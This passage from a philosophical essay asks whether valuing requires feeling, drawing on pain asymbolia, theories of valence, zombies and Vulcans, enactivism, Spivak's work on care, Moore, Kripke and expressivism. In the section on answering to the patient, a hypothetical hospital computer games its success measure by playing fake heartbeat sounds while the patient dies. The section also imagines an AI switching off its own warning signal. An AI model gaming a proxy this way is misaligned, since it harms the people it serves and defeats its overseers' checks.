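Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which people seem to feel pain without its usual effects. It usually follows damage to a part of the brain called the insula. People with asymbolia say that a pinprick or a pinch is painful, but they don't pull away, and some smile or laugh. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988. The patients could recognise painful stimuli but showed little or no distress, and also failed to react to threatening gestures.

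The usual interpretation is that pain has two parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that asymbolia removes the unpleasantness. In 2015, Colin Klein proposed instead that people with asymbolia feel ordinary pain but no longer care about their own bodies. In his view, pain is a command to protect a part of the body, and a command motivates only those who accept its authority. A soldier, for example, may hear a civilian's order but see no reason to obey it.

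The patients' lack of reaction to threats favours Klein. If asymbolia only made pain less unpleasant, they should still dodge a blow, just as someone with a numb mouth still doesn't want the dentist's drill to slip. The usual reading could also explain this if fear depends on the damaged part of the brain too. Both readings could be right, since not caring about one's body may be why pain in it doesn't feel bad.

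A man with a different kind of stroke showed nearly the reverse. When experimenters stimulated his left hand with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and wanted to avoid it. He rejected every description on a list that included "hot", "burning" and "slight pain". So the sensation of pain and its badness seem able to occur separately, in people as well as in theory.

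Asymbolia bears on the premise that a feeling can make something matter by itself. If Klein is right, a patient can have the same sensation as anyone else and not mind it, because they lack a lasting concern for their body. This fits accounts on which caring is a standing state that gives particular feelings their importance. It doesn't count against the influence view, since these patients also lack the influence that would make them pull their hands away. But they lack distress and fear too, so we can't tell from their case whether caring for one's body consists in that influence or in a wider pattern that includes those feelings.

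### What valence is

The badness of pain is an example of valence, the positive or negative aspect of an experience. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, notes a growing view among scientists that all emotions, moods and felt desires share a single kind of valence, which serves as a common scale for intuitive decisions. Philosophers have two main theories of valence. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend the view that valence is a command about the experience it belongs to, so that pleasure amounts to "more of me!" and displeasure to "less of me!" Carruthers defends the view that valence represents things as good or bad without needing a concept of goodness, just as one can see that one crowd is larger than another without counting.

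What Ana cares about depends a good deal on which theory of valence is right. If valence is a command about her own experience, and her decisions rest on valence, then every decision she makes aims at getting or avoiding some experience of her own. Her worry about Ben's illness would be a command to reduce the worry, and she could satisfy it by taking a sedative. If her worry instead represents his illness as bad, only his recovery would fix what she is worried about.

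Carruthers's main argument is based on what valence responds to. The brain appraises things by whether they have tended to help or harm an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, or whether they predict things that have. For example, nausea after a chicken salad can put someone off chicken for weeks. Valence carries the result of this appraisal, which is the only reason it guides decisions and learning well. On leading theories of representation, this is enough for valence to represent adaptive value. Defenders of the command theory must therefore accept that valence is at least a representation, and Carruthers sees nothing left for the command to explain. A person learns that apples are better than expected because an apple turned out to have more value than the brain had predicted, and this explanation is complete without any mention of commands.

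The argument leaves the other side with the burden of proof, but a state could both describe something and direct action. A bee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there, and it seems pointless to ask which it really does. Some people will wonder why a mere representation of goodness should move anyone. Carruthers replies that it does so indirectly. Brains choose whichever option has the best valence overall, and the resulting intention produces the action.

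He adds that if valence signals were commands, one would expect them in areas involved in planning movements or keeping goals in mind, but researchers find positive valence in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. This argument is weaker because it relies on the value theory of the orbitofrontal cortex, which Hayden and Niv reject and Perkins and Rich's recordings make doubtful. In March 2026, *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* also described neurons in monkeys' ventral striatum whose signals shift from representing an option's value to representing the choice of an action as the decision develops. Electrical stimulation at some sites there made monkeys more likely to choose an object, and at other sites less likely. Such a region could contain descriptions, commands or both.

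Carruthers also observes that people find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident. If the horror were a command to have less of the experience, they should look away at once, whereas it makes sense to pay attention to something bad. A defender of the command view could reply that looking is often the first step towards dealing with a danger. That would explain why people look at a bear, but it is harder to explain this way why they slow down to see a wreck on the other side of the motorway.

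In Carruthers's theory, an appraisal affects behaviour through valence, but it also directly triggers urges to act, such as urges to freeze or run. He uses this to explain how an animal can be motivated without enjoyment, and the rats at the shock rod would be an example. If he is right, some influences on choice present their objects as good and others do not, which is what Johnston's urge to turn doorknobs was meant to show. Carruthers thinks that valence can also be unconscious. Someone proof-reading a dull article reads the word "island" and suddenly thinks of a holiday in the Caribbean. In his view, the memory caught her attention because it was already pleasant before she was aware of it. So even a correct theory of valence would not narrow the explanatory gap.

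Two papers from 2026 question whether valuing is a single thing that one theory could explain. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026) argues that researchers have treated two things as one: the pleasant or unpleasant character of experiences, and an abstract value signal used to compare options. The first seems to vary with the sense involved. Most of the brain activity that goes with pleasant and unpleasant tastes, for example, does not also go with pleasant and unpleasant sights. But the evidence for a valence common to all the senses overlaps heavily with the evidence for value signals in decisions. If this is right, researchers could find the scale on which Ana's brain compares Ben with a concert without finding what makes her evenings with him pleasant. Anyone who shares Hayden and Niv's doubts about value signals should also have the same doubts about this general valence.

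*What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?* (2026) proposes that calling an emotion positive or negative explains little about its effects, which depend more on the particular appraisal and the actions it prepares. Fear and anger are both negative, but people run from what they fear and confront what angers them. The paper would still use "valence" to describe how people feel about their feelings, which depends partly on their goals and moral standards. Ana's worry about Ben is unpleasant, but she may think it is right to worry while he is in hospital, and would be disturbed to find herself cheerful. A single number for her state could not show both that she is suffering and that she would not want to feel otherwise.

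## Whether something that feels nothing can value

People with asymbolia still have many feelings, and the rats that chewed the shock rod could presumably still enjoy sugar. No experiment has removed every feeling from a person and left the rest of the mind working. Philosophers therefore rely on imagined beings, chiefly zombies and Vulcans, to ask whether valuing needs feeling.

Zombie Ana, the duplicate of Ana who has no experience, rings Ben on Saturdays, cries when he is ill and says she is worried. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers defines a philosophical Vulcan as a conscious being that cannot feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A Vulcan consciously perceives, thinks and acts, and it may still pursue science or help the people around it because it judges these goals important.

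Chalmers's Vulcans show no anger or joy, so a Vulcan friend of Ben's would not cry at his bedside. If caring is a pattern of attention, emotional response, deliberation and choice, zombie Ana has the whole pattern and the Vulcan has only part of it. Someone who thinks this pattern is enough for valuing should therefore be more confident that the zombie values things than that the Vulcan does, while someone who thinks valuing requires conscious judgement should be more confident about the Vulcan.

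One can also imagine a Vulcan that behaves exactly as Ana does. Smithies calls such beings hedonic zombies in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. They consciously see and think, but unconscious motivations move them to act in place of the pleasant and unpleasant feelings that people have. A hedonic zombie would see Ben's grey face, think that he looked worse and burst into tears, without feeling any distress. This case is the clearest test of whether feeling is necessary, since nothing else about Ana has changed.

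### The case for felt attraction

Smithies and Weiss, who think Quinn's man has no desire to turn on radios, have a theory of why feelings give people reasons to act. It concerns basic desires, which people have for no further reason, but one can adapt it to valuing:

1. If someone values a thing for its own sake, their valuing it gives them a reason to act that needs no support from other reasons.
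2. Only felt attraction or aversion, or a tendency to feel them, can give someone a reason of this kind.
3. Therefore, a being that cannot feel attraction or aversion cannot value anything for its own sake.

The mention of a tendency matters because people can act on a tendency to feel something without feeling it at the time. Someone who hates tomatoes can leave them off her plate while deep in conversation, without feeling any disgust. Similarly, Ana still values Ben in dreamless sleep, but she retains the capacity to feel, so her case does not show that a being without that capacity could value anything.

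Smithies and Weiss defend the second premise by ruling out the alternatives. Quinn's man, who is disposed to turn on radios, is supposed to show that a disposition alone gives no reason to act. An experience without feeling gives no reason either. Someone might see that a stranger is suffering and be entirely neutral about it, and the sight alone would not favour helping over walking on. A belief that helping is good supports helping only to the extent that there are reasons for the belief. If Quinn's man came to believe, on no grounds, that turning on radios was worthwhile, he would still have no reason to do it. Felt attraction doesn't need further reasons behind it, because it presents its object as good. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no beliefs about the value of eating.

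The elimination is least convincing about beliefs. Chalmers points out that the same demand for further reasons would threaten beliefs about mathematics, where philosophers have familiar replies. Perhaps some beliefs need no support from others, or beliefs can support one another. If so, a Vulcan might be justified in believing that suffering is bad. Smithies and Weiss even allow that their neutral witness presumably has some reason to believe that relieving suffering is worthwhile, and so a reason to help.

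They could reply that this reason comes from whatever justifies the belief, not from the witness's valuing anything. But that reply casts doubt on the first premise. Ana's reasons for visiting Ben include his loneliness and their long friendship. Her valuing him may consist partly in responding to these reasons, and may not add any new ones. A Vulcan could respond to the same reasons.

Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the felt quality of attraction explains why feelings give people reasons, and proposes looking at the function of the feelings instead. If Shaw is right, and something can have that function without the felt quality, zombie Ana may have the same reasons as Ana.

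Another argument for the same conclusion starts from an ambiguity in "want". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, in which a man longs to be out in the fresh air but goes, with a sinking heart, to sit with a depressed friend. Because the man chose freely, he wanted the visit more than the fresh air in the first sense, but in the second sense he did not want it at all.

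Heathwood then describes a being with only the first kind of desire. It plays chess and aims to win, but winning does not appeal to it and it would not mind losing. It wins the way IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. He concludes that winning does this player no good. His subject is well-being, but it is natural to add that the player does not value winning either.

Both examples need care when applied to valuing. Gosling's man is not attracted to the visit, yet he may well value his friend, and going is good evidence that he does. But he may also hate the thought of his friend being alone, so he is not an example of valuing without feeling. Saying that the chess player "won't mind" losing suggests both that it feels no disappointment and that it does nothing about a defeat. If it felt nothing but spent weeks studying each loss, turned down easier opponents, and judged chess to be one of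 the finest things anyone has invented, it would be much less obvious that it did not value winning. The original example mainly confirms, as Quinn's did, that a bare disposition is not enough.

### The case for valuing without feeling

Chalmers distinguishes desires that rest on feeling from desires that rest on judgement. He might want a good meal because he will enjoy it, and want to advance science because he thinks it important. Vulcans have only the second kind. They believe their goals are worth pursuing, and they do what they think will achieve them. Chalmers grants that someone could insist "caring" is emotional by definition, but he says that what Vulcans do "certainly seems to count as a sort of valuing".

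He adds that Vulcans say they value things and live accordingly. Their saying so is poor evidence, since zombie Ana says the same and depressed Tomas sincerely said he valued a partnership he had stopped caring about, but the way they live is better evidence. A Vulcan who gives up a comfortable post to finish an experiment, defends the work against critics and would refuse a pill that ended its interest in the work meets every condition of the repaired influence view.

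The intuition that something can value without feeling may come partly from our own psychology. Chalmers observes that people do many mundane things without any pleasure. But if pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions, as Carruthers holds in *Pleasure and Desire*, a scientist who imagines being a Vulcan is drawing on ambitions that have always involved some feeling. Nobody would be able to check from memory what it is like to pursue a goal without feeling.

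One of Chalmers's arguments about moral status can be adapted to valuing, in a form that depends less on imagining a Vulcan. Some people have a much narrower emotional range than others. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of positive feelings. If all of Ana's feelings shrank by a tenth, fifty times in a row, while her plans, judgements and loyalty to Ben stayed the same, her feelings would have about half of one per cent of their old strength. It would be odd to say that she then valued Ben one two-hundredth as much, or that removing the last trace of feeling would end her valuing him altogether.

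The first of these points is stronger than the second. How much someone values a thing does not seem to be proportional to how strongly they feel, but valuing it could still require some feeling. A compass needle needs some magnetism to point north, although doubling that magnetism would not change where it points.

Luke Roelofs has proposed a position between the two camps, and both Smithies and Chalmers discuss it. Roelofs holds that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that can motivate it rationally, and leaves open which states those are. On a parallel account of valuing, a being would value something only if it consciously felt or thought that the thing was worth pursuing. The Vulcan would then value science if its conscious judgement that science is important could motivate it rationally. Zombie Ana would value nothing, because she has no conscious feelings or thoughts.

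A Vulcan can understand that an important thing deserves time and effort and should sometimes take priority over other things, which is much of what people understand by "important". One might doubt that a Vulcan understands the word, since perhaps someone who has never felt anything good or bad can only use it as a person blind from birth uses "scarlet". But "important" seems less tied to a particular experience than "scarlet" is.

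Other philosophers argue that a system can have desires without being conscious. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) combine theories that allow this with theories on which satisfying something's desires is good for it. They argue that some AI systems may therefore have lives that can go well or badly for them, though they don't claim to have shown this conclusively. Only the claim about desire bears on valuing, and it doesn't by itself show that a system without experience can value anything, since an unwilling addict desires a drug that he doesn't value.

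By stipulation, however, zombie Ana has not only desires but also whatever endorsement, emotional pattern and long-term plans distinguish Ana from the addict, insofar as these consist in what mental states do. Anyone who still denies that Ben matters to her must be using "matters to her" to describe how he appears in her experience. That is a reasonable use of the words, but it describes felt concern, and the dispute is about whether valuing requires felt concern. The zombie case therefore shows more clearly than any other what functionalists about valuing are committed to, but it does not show that they are wrong.

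### Valuing and mattering morally

Most of these philosophers want to know whom we should protect, and their intuitions about that can distort their answers about valuing. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, although nothing is good or bad for a rainforest from its own point of view. Chalmers answers that killing the Vulcan would be just as bad even if it affected nobody else. If he is right, the Vulcan might still matter because it is conscious or can think, not because it values anything.

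Whether something can value is a separate question from whether it matters morally. A newborn baby in pain matters morally, whether or not it values anything yet. Conversely, Chalmers allows, for the sake of argument, that zombies have unemotional desires, though he is inclined to think they do not matter morally.

Smithies links the questions through Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must be connected in some way with what they would find compelling or attractive. He illustrates it with the Blob, a conscious creature that drifts on the ocean floor. It can see something red and think "That is red", but it is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. It is hard to see how anyone could benefit or harm it. The Blob clearly values nothing, and it is a good counterexample to the claim that consciousness alone gives a being moral status. We can infer much less from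 it about the Vulcan scientist, who has projects and thinks they are worthwhile.

Smithies also argues that anyone who grants Vulcans moral status because of what motivates them must grant it to zombies too. That is hard to accept for people who believe that only conscious beings matter morally. It is much easier for them to accept that zombies can value things, because they can still deny that zombies matter. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit defends a consciousness requirement against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, but a requirement on welfare leaves open whether an unconscious system could value something. By contrast, Carruthers argued in *Sympathy and subjectivity* that the most basic mental harm is the thwarting of a desire and has nothing to do with how anything feels.

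A being may also matter morally in more than one way. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen separates concern for a being's welfare from respect for its authority to run its own life, and asks whether we could owe some beings only respect. A Vulcan might be one of them. If it asked us not to interfere with its experiment, we might have to comply because the experiment was a goal it had set itself, even if nothing could make its life go better or worse.

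### A stake in how things go

Some critics of machine minds think machines lack a concern for themselves rather than a feeling. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that following even an ordinary story draws on a sense of what shame, success or death means to someone, and that only a being that cares who it is can have that sense. Deep Blue's choices favoured winning, but nothing in its own existence depended on the result.

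Enactivists, who explain the mind by starting from living things, have a theory of where such a stake comes from. Vogelmann (2024) sets it out in *Enactive Evaluative Sentimentalism*, drawing on the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti. A living cell is a network of chemical processes that sustain one another. The cell is precarious because these processes run down without this mutual support. Some cells also monitor their own condition and respond to it. A bacterium that needs sugar swims towards higher concentrations of it and away from poisons. It thereby treats sugar as good and poison as bad, without representing them as such. Radiation may kill the bacterium but has no significance for it, because the bacterium cannot detect or respond to radiation.

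On this view the bacterium has a kind of concern, though Vogelmann says that concern is "enacted, not necessarily experienced". The view also distinguishes the bacterium from a thermostat, while Pope and Turner compare most shards to either one. A bacterium that stopped seeking sugar would soon die, but a thermostat's switching keeps the room warm without helping the thermostat to continue existing. Zombie Ana differs from Deep Blue on this view because she eats, breathes and can die, so she has as much at stake as Ana does.

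But a need to stay alive is a poor model for most of what people value. Ana could survive without Ben, and parents sometimes die to save their children. Suppose Quinn's man had to turn on a radio every morning to keep his heart beating. He would have an enormous stake in radios, but would value them only as a diabetic values insulin. Enactivists can say that things first matter to a living being because it has to survive, and that social animals build further concerns on top of this. That is a plausible history, but it doesn't show that the later concerns require a need to survive, just as the origin of writing in clay marks doesn't show that writing requires clay.

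Engineers could also give a machine something to lose, for example by building a robot that must reach a charger before its memory is wiped. If this gave the robot a concern of its own, the enactive view would support reduction, since being organised in a certain way would have been enough to produce that concern. Enactivists may object that the robot's parts do not continually rebuild one another as a cell's do, but they would then have to explain why that difference matters for caring about a friend.

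In seminar slides that draw on joint work with the mathematician David Spivak, Rousse (2025) ties care to vulnerability and mortality. Rousse treats "values" as abstractions from care that are useful for planning but liable to detach people from what they cared about. For example, a company that adopts customer satisfaction as a value may run its warehouses dangerously to achieve it. Rousse describes care as being drawn to tend something and bring out the best in it, and says it "resists complete formalization".

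This counts against the view that everything Ana cares about can be written down as a list of weighted goals. It counts less against reduction, because a mechanism can do things that nobody can state as a rule. Ana can't say how she recognises Ben's face, but a mechanism in her brain does it. Mortality also seems less important than vulnerability, because Ana could still lose Ben even if she were going to live for ever.

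### Answering to the patient

Spivak (2026) develops the idea in *Who cares about a computation?*, an August essay that begins with the people, often women, who worked as "computers" before the machines existed. Alan Turing saw that they read what was on a page, erased and wrote, moved to other pages and kept track of where they were, and he designed an abstract machine that did the same. He left out why they did the work. One may have cared about the mission, another about her family and another about doing mathematics well.

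On Spivak's provisional account, caring about something means seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and trying to stay faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared for the patient would rush to the bedside on hearing about this, even if she had no perfect definition of success beforehand. She is answerable to the patient's actual condition, which no definition captures completely.

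Probability theory can capture part of this difference. Suppose the patient is equally likely to be alive or dead, a living patient always makes the detector beep, and a dead one makes it beep 1% of the time because of faults. By Bayes' rule:

P(alive | beep) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

Once the sound device is running, the detector beeps whether or not the patient is alive, so a beep leaves the probability that the patient is alive at 0.5. A computer that aims for beeps gains from installing the device. A computer that aims for the patient to be alive gains nothing and loses a source of information, so it has a reason to leave the detector alone and to look for other evidence when the detector fails. Wanting juice differs from wanting reward in a similar way.

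This computer could still go wrong, because "alive" is a category in its model. It might keep a patient breathing with no hope of waking and count that as a complete success. A good carer would notice that keeping him alive no longer achieved what she had wanted for him. But she notices this through her other concerns, her knowledge of the patient and what his family tells her, none of which rules out a mechanism.

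Spivak does not rule one out either. He says flatly that present-day computers do not care, but bets that someone will invent ones that do. He imagines an AI that takes responsibility for the servers it runs on, tries to find out how they really are and changes its plans when they degrade, and he grants that all of this "could in principle be implemented computationally". His objection is therefore to present machines, and to any theory that equates caring with pursuing a fixed goal. (Part of his evidence is that language models do poor work unless he keeps checking it. That is a complaint about reliability, and an indifferent employee can be very reliable.)

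Spivak does not think that keeping track of the servers would be enough, however well the AI did it. Something would also have to make the AI want them to be all right, so that their decline bothered it, and he admits that he doesn't know how to specify this. He suggests that fixing the server should be the easiest way to stop the bother. But if the AI fixes servers only for that reason, the signal that bothers it has become another heartbeat detector, and the AI will switch it off as soon as that is easier. By Spivak's own account of care, the AI would have to keep trying to fix the servers even when it could easily stop being bothered, just as Ana wants Ben to recover and doesn't merely want to stop worrying about him.

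It also matters whether the bother has to be felt. Spivak compares it to waking at night in a cold sweat over a neglected problem. If it only has to be a signal that keeps pulling attention back and is hard to override, engineers could try to build it, and zombie Ana already has it. If it has to be unpleasant, the complaint that machines have nothing at stake amounts to saying that they have no feelings. Spivak conjectures that care is one ingredient of consciousness, and recommends asking how care arises and moves us before tackling consciousness as a whole.

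## Evaluation and the possibility of being wrong

If Spivak's hospital computer counted a patient who would never wake as a success, it would seem natural to call this a mistake about what is good for him. Ana may be making a similar mistake about her friendship, if Ben has been using her. It is harder to see how an influence on her choices could be wrong. A current that carries a boat towards the left bank may be strong or weak, but it isn't mistaken about the left bank. This suggests an objection to the influence view:

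1. Someone who evaluates a thing can be mistaken about it.
2. An influence on choice merely occurs, strongly or weakly, and is never mistaken.
3. Therefore, evaluating a thing is not just being influenced in its favour.

Premise 2 needs more support than the fact that influences merely occur. Ana's belief that Ben is at home also merely occurs in her, with more or less confidence, yet it is false when he is out. It can be false because it has a content that may or may not match the world. The objector should therefore say that an influence on choice has no such content. Pope and Turner's definition requires only that the influence favour something, and it is hard to say when favouring Ben is correct without using a word like "worth" or "should".

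Many of Ana's possible errors are easy to explain. If she favours Ben because she thinks he is honest, and he isn't, the mistake is in her belief. It is harder to explain evaluations that seem wrong even though the person has the facts right. Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) gives the example of people who thought they should enslave defeated enemies. Some of them must have known well what slavery was like, and we still think they were wrong.

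The essay also includes a useful test case, in which someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Yudkowsky says, as most people would, that killing would still not be right. A weak version of the pill would give Ana a craving to kill that horrified her. A stronger version would also change her plans, feelings and judgements, so that she kept endorsing killing however long she reflected. On the repaired influence view, only the stronger version would make her value killing. This result is acceptable, since people do value terrible things. But we also want to say that the pill has not made killing good, and perhaps that Ana is now mistaken about it.

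### Moore's question and Kripke's sum

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore considered the suggestion that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If it did, anyone who asked "We desire to desire this, but is it good?" would only be asking whether we desire to desire something that we desire to desire, which nobody would wonder about. But the question seems open, because someone who understands it perfectly can still wonder about the answer. Moore thought any definition of "good" in terms of natural or psychological facts would fail in the same way, and concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define.

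His conclusion goes further than his evidence. People could once wonder whether water was H2O, even though it is. Even a correct definition may be hard to recognise, as when a child uses the word "circle" for years before learning that all the points on a circle are equally far from its centre. But people stop wondering whether water is H2O once they learn the chemistry, and a reductionist has to explain why someone who knew everything about our desires might still wonder whether we ought to have them.

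Saul Kripke raised a related difficulty about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier answers fit both functions, and her disposition to answer 125 does not settle that she meant addition. We can use a disposition to predict her answer, but not to determine whether it is correct. Suppose she tends to forget to carry, and so is disposed to answer 115. If her dispositions settled what she meant, 115 would be correct for the function she meant, and she would have made no mistake.

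Similarly, suppose Ana values her friendship with Ben but forgets his birthday every year. If valuing the friendship were just being disposed to do whatever she does about it, she could never fall short of what she values. The obvious repair is to count only what she would do when rested, attentive and well informed. Kripke thought that such repairs tend to be circular, because we end up choosing as "good conditions" those in which the person gets things right. But this argument, like Helm's point about what Mary ought to feel, is as much a problem for functional accounts of belief as for those of valuing, and anyone who thinks a brain can add already needs an answer to it.

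### The attitude and the property

Moore wrote about goodness, a property of things, whereas the influence view is about valuing, an attitude people have. One can reduce the attitude without reducing the property, just as one can give a complete psychological account of belief in black holes without explaining what black holes are. Moore could have agreed that Ana's valuing Ben is a pattern of nerve activity and still held that goodness is not part of nature. Lewis wanted to reduce both, but someone who thinks he failed with goodness may still think he succeeded with valuing.

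A reductionist about the attitude can therefore say that Ana's valuing consists in what it does, and that it is mistaken when the thing she values isn't valuable. For the attitude to be mistaken in this way, it must be connected with value somehow. Salt's lack of beauty doesn't make a craving for salt mistaken, because the craving has nothing to do with beauty.

### Taking something to be a reason

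Valuing something doesn't seem to be the same as judging it good, though that would be the simplest connection between the two. The climber values climbing without thinking it best, and the music lover has no use for the death metal she judges good. T. M. Scanlon gave a subtler account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), on which to value something is to take oneself to have reasons for certain positive attitudes towards it and for acting in certain ways. Ana, for example, takes Ben's loneliness to be a reason to visit him. The music lover can agree that other people have reason to go to concerts without thinking that she does.

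This account easily explains Ana's error after the conversion pill. She takes herself to have reasons to kill, but she has none. The explanation relies on facts about reasons, though, and Scanlon does not try to explain these beyond saying that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something. David Lewis complained that explaining valuing as believing valuable is circular unless one can also say what that belief consists in. A functionalist could try to say what it is for Ana to treat Ben's loneliness as a reason. Perhaps she gives it weight when she decides, mentions it when people ask why she went, and stops giving it weight once she learns that Ben has company. Someone who thinks this leaves out her seeing the loneliness as a reason will have the same complaint about "reason" that they had about "value".

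Sharon Street looks for a standard of error within the attitude of valuing itself. She argues that valuing an end partly consists in taking oneself to have reason to pursue the means one knows are necessary. Suppose a man says that he values saving a child and knows that only pressing a button will save her, but thinks he has no reason at all to press it. On Street's view, he does not really value saving the child, so he has not made a mistake about the button.

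Yudkowsky's essay has a similar example. A child is strapped to a railway track, and pressing a button pulls a string, which flips a switch that stops the train. Yudkowsky asks whether there could be a morality on which we should save the child and pull the string, but should not flip the switch or press the button. People who can imagine that human life has no value find this much harder to imagine.

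Yudkowsky also describes a simple machine that handles means and ends correctly. It searches backwards from situations in which the child lives and flags whatever leads to them, so the flag passes from the switch to the string to the button. It also searches forwards from the actions open to it, and when the two searches meet, it has a plan and carries it out. A mechanism can therefore produce the pattern that Street describes. It can also account for occasional lapses. A state that hardly ever led someone to the means would not be valuing, but a state that usually does so can sometimes fail, and the failure is then a departure from the pattern that makes it valuing.

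However, this standard applies only to how values fit together. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torture for its own sake would have reason to torture people. The same would be true of Ana after the conversion pill if her new values were coherent. We could fear her and lock her up, but on Street's view she would not be making a mistake. Critics take this as a reason to reject the view. Street replies that such a person would be far stranger than any actual tyrant, whose values are never so coherent, and that our reactions to the example may be reactions to ordinary tyrants.

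### What we would value in ideal conditions

A standard that goes beyond coherence might come from what people would favour under better conditions. Smith builds such a theory from three claims that seem plausible separately but inconsistent together: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes one must have some motivation to act on it, and motivation requires desire, which no belief seems to guarantee. The theory reconciles these claims by treating the moral belief as a belief about desire. In the version in *The Moral Problem*, judging an action desirable means believing that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. This belief can be false, and someone who holds it without any corresponding desire is irrational by a standard she accepts.

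Lewis's ideal conditions are less demanding. He asks what we would be disposed to value if we imagined the thing as fully and vividly as we could. Ana would be wrong to value her friendship if people like her would not be disposed to value it after imagining it that thoroughly, including the lies.

Neither pill would change what is valuable if Ana alone took it, because Lewis's theory is about what "we" are disposed to value. But suppose someone put the conversion pill in the world's water supply. If values depend on the dispositions people would then have, killing would become good. Lewis could avoid this by tying values to the dispositions we actually have, before the water is drugged. Lewis said his theory doesn't quite make different things valuable if we are differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort". His discomfort is understandable, since people in the drugged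 world could tie the word "value" to their own dispositions in the same way, and say just as truly that killing is good.

Such a theory may also fail to capture what we ordinarily mean. Lewis claimed that when we investigate values, we ignore any possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, and that his theory explains this because there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, replies that someone can care a lot about keeping her surroundings spotless yet doubt that this has great value. Lewis had asked for a detailed story in which something is valuable although we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse, and Svavarsdóttir suggests that theology can supply the details. A believer might think that God has given some things value even though no human being would ever warm to them, however vividly they were imagined.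 Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis hasn't successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept, though it might still be worth adopting as a reform.

Suppose an oracle tells Ana that in ideal conditions she would be disposed to value the friendship. She might reply, "So what?" Philippa Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette, which Smith discusses, shows why this reply is hard to answer. Etiquette required a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person. Someone could know this rule and break it without caring, and nobody would call him irrational. It is easy to find standards by which an influence counts as mistaken, but much harder to show that a person has reason to care about them.

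Svavarsdóttir suggests that defenders of Lewis should say that people ask about value to go through an exercise of thought and feeling, not to learn a fact about their dispositions. The oracle would then be as unwelcome as someone who named the murderer on the first page of a thriller. This account fits a person wondering what to do with her life, but someone with ten seconds to decide which of two people to pull from a river would be very glad of an oracle.

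Smith can answer "So what?" directly, because it would be irrational to ignore what one believes one would want if fully rational. But he hopes that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. If they would not, then on his theory nothing is desirable in the sense we intended, and our moral beliefs are false. Byrnes gives some reasons to doubt that they would. When people reflect, they change their views about how to reflect, which affects every later step. Suppose Ana reads one book that persuades her to trust her gut and another that persuades her to distrust it. The book she reads first may determine how she responds to the second, and so what she concludes. Byrnes thinks that the outcome of reflection may depend on the order of the steps in this way, or that people may keep returning to views they had already left. He also expects different people to reach different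 conclusions, because drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength from person to person.

We cannot deal with the conversion pill simply by excluding drugs from ideal conditions. An antidepressant might restore Barak's concern for Abby, and we would not say that he sees less clearly after taking it. To allow his drug and forbid Ana's, we would have to say that his restores good judgement and hers destroys it. This is Kripke's circle again, since we would be using a view about what is worth valuing to decide which conditions are ideal.

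### Attitudes instead of descriptions

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard accept that valuing has a practical role but deny that evaluations describe a special property. Gibbard argues in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that to call an action rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. For Blackburn, someone who says that a friendship is worth having expresses a stable attitude in its favour. These views, known as expressivism, suit a reductionist about the attitude of valuing, because they leave no further property of value to reduce. They also explain why Moore's question stays open, since however much Ana learns about people's desires, she still has to decide what to favour.

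On this account, calling an attitude mistaken is itself an evaluation. When Ana says that killing would be wrong even if a pill made her approve of it, she is expressing her present opposition to killing in the imagined case where she has taken the pill. Her approval in that case makes no difference, because she is not describing what she would approve of. When she says that she may be wrong about Ben, she is allowing that her attitude might change if she changed in a way she would now regard as an improvement, such as becoming less easily flattered.

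Andy Egan pointed out in 2007 that Blackburn's account treats a person's own deepest values differently from other people's. Suppose Ana has a value that no change she would regard as an improvement could dislodge. She can think that other people's deepest values are mistaken, but on this account it is hard to see what she could mean by thinking that her own is. If the conversion pill made her value killing, she would be just as secure in that value. Blackburn disputes this, but Egan seems right that people can wonder whether even their firmest values are mistaken without having any particular improvement in mind.

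Expressivists also have to explain how evaluations work within longer sentences. Someone can say "If the friendship is worth having, it is worth the train fare" without favouring the friendship, so the first half can't be expressing that attitude. In his quasi-realism, Blackburn tries to show how sentences that express attitudes can still work in conditionals, negations and arguments as ordinary statements do. Philosophers still disagree about whether he succeeds.

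### Reactions that make sense

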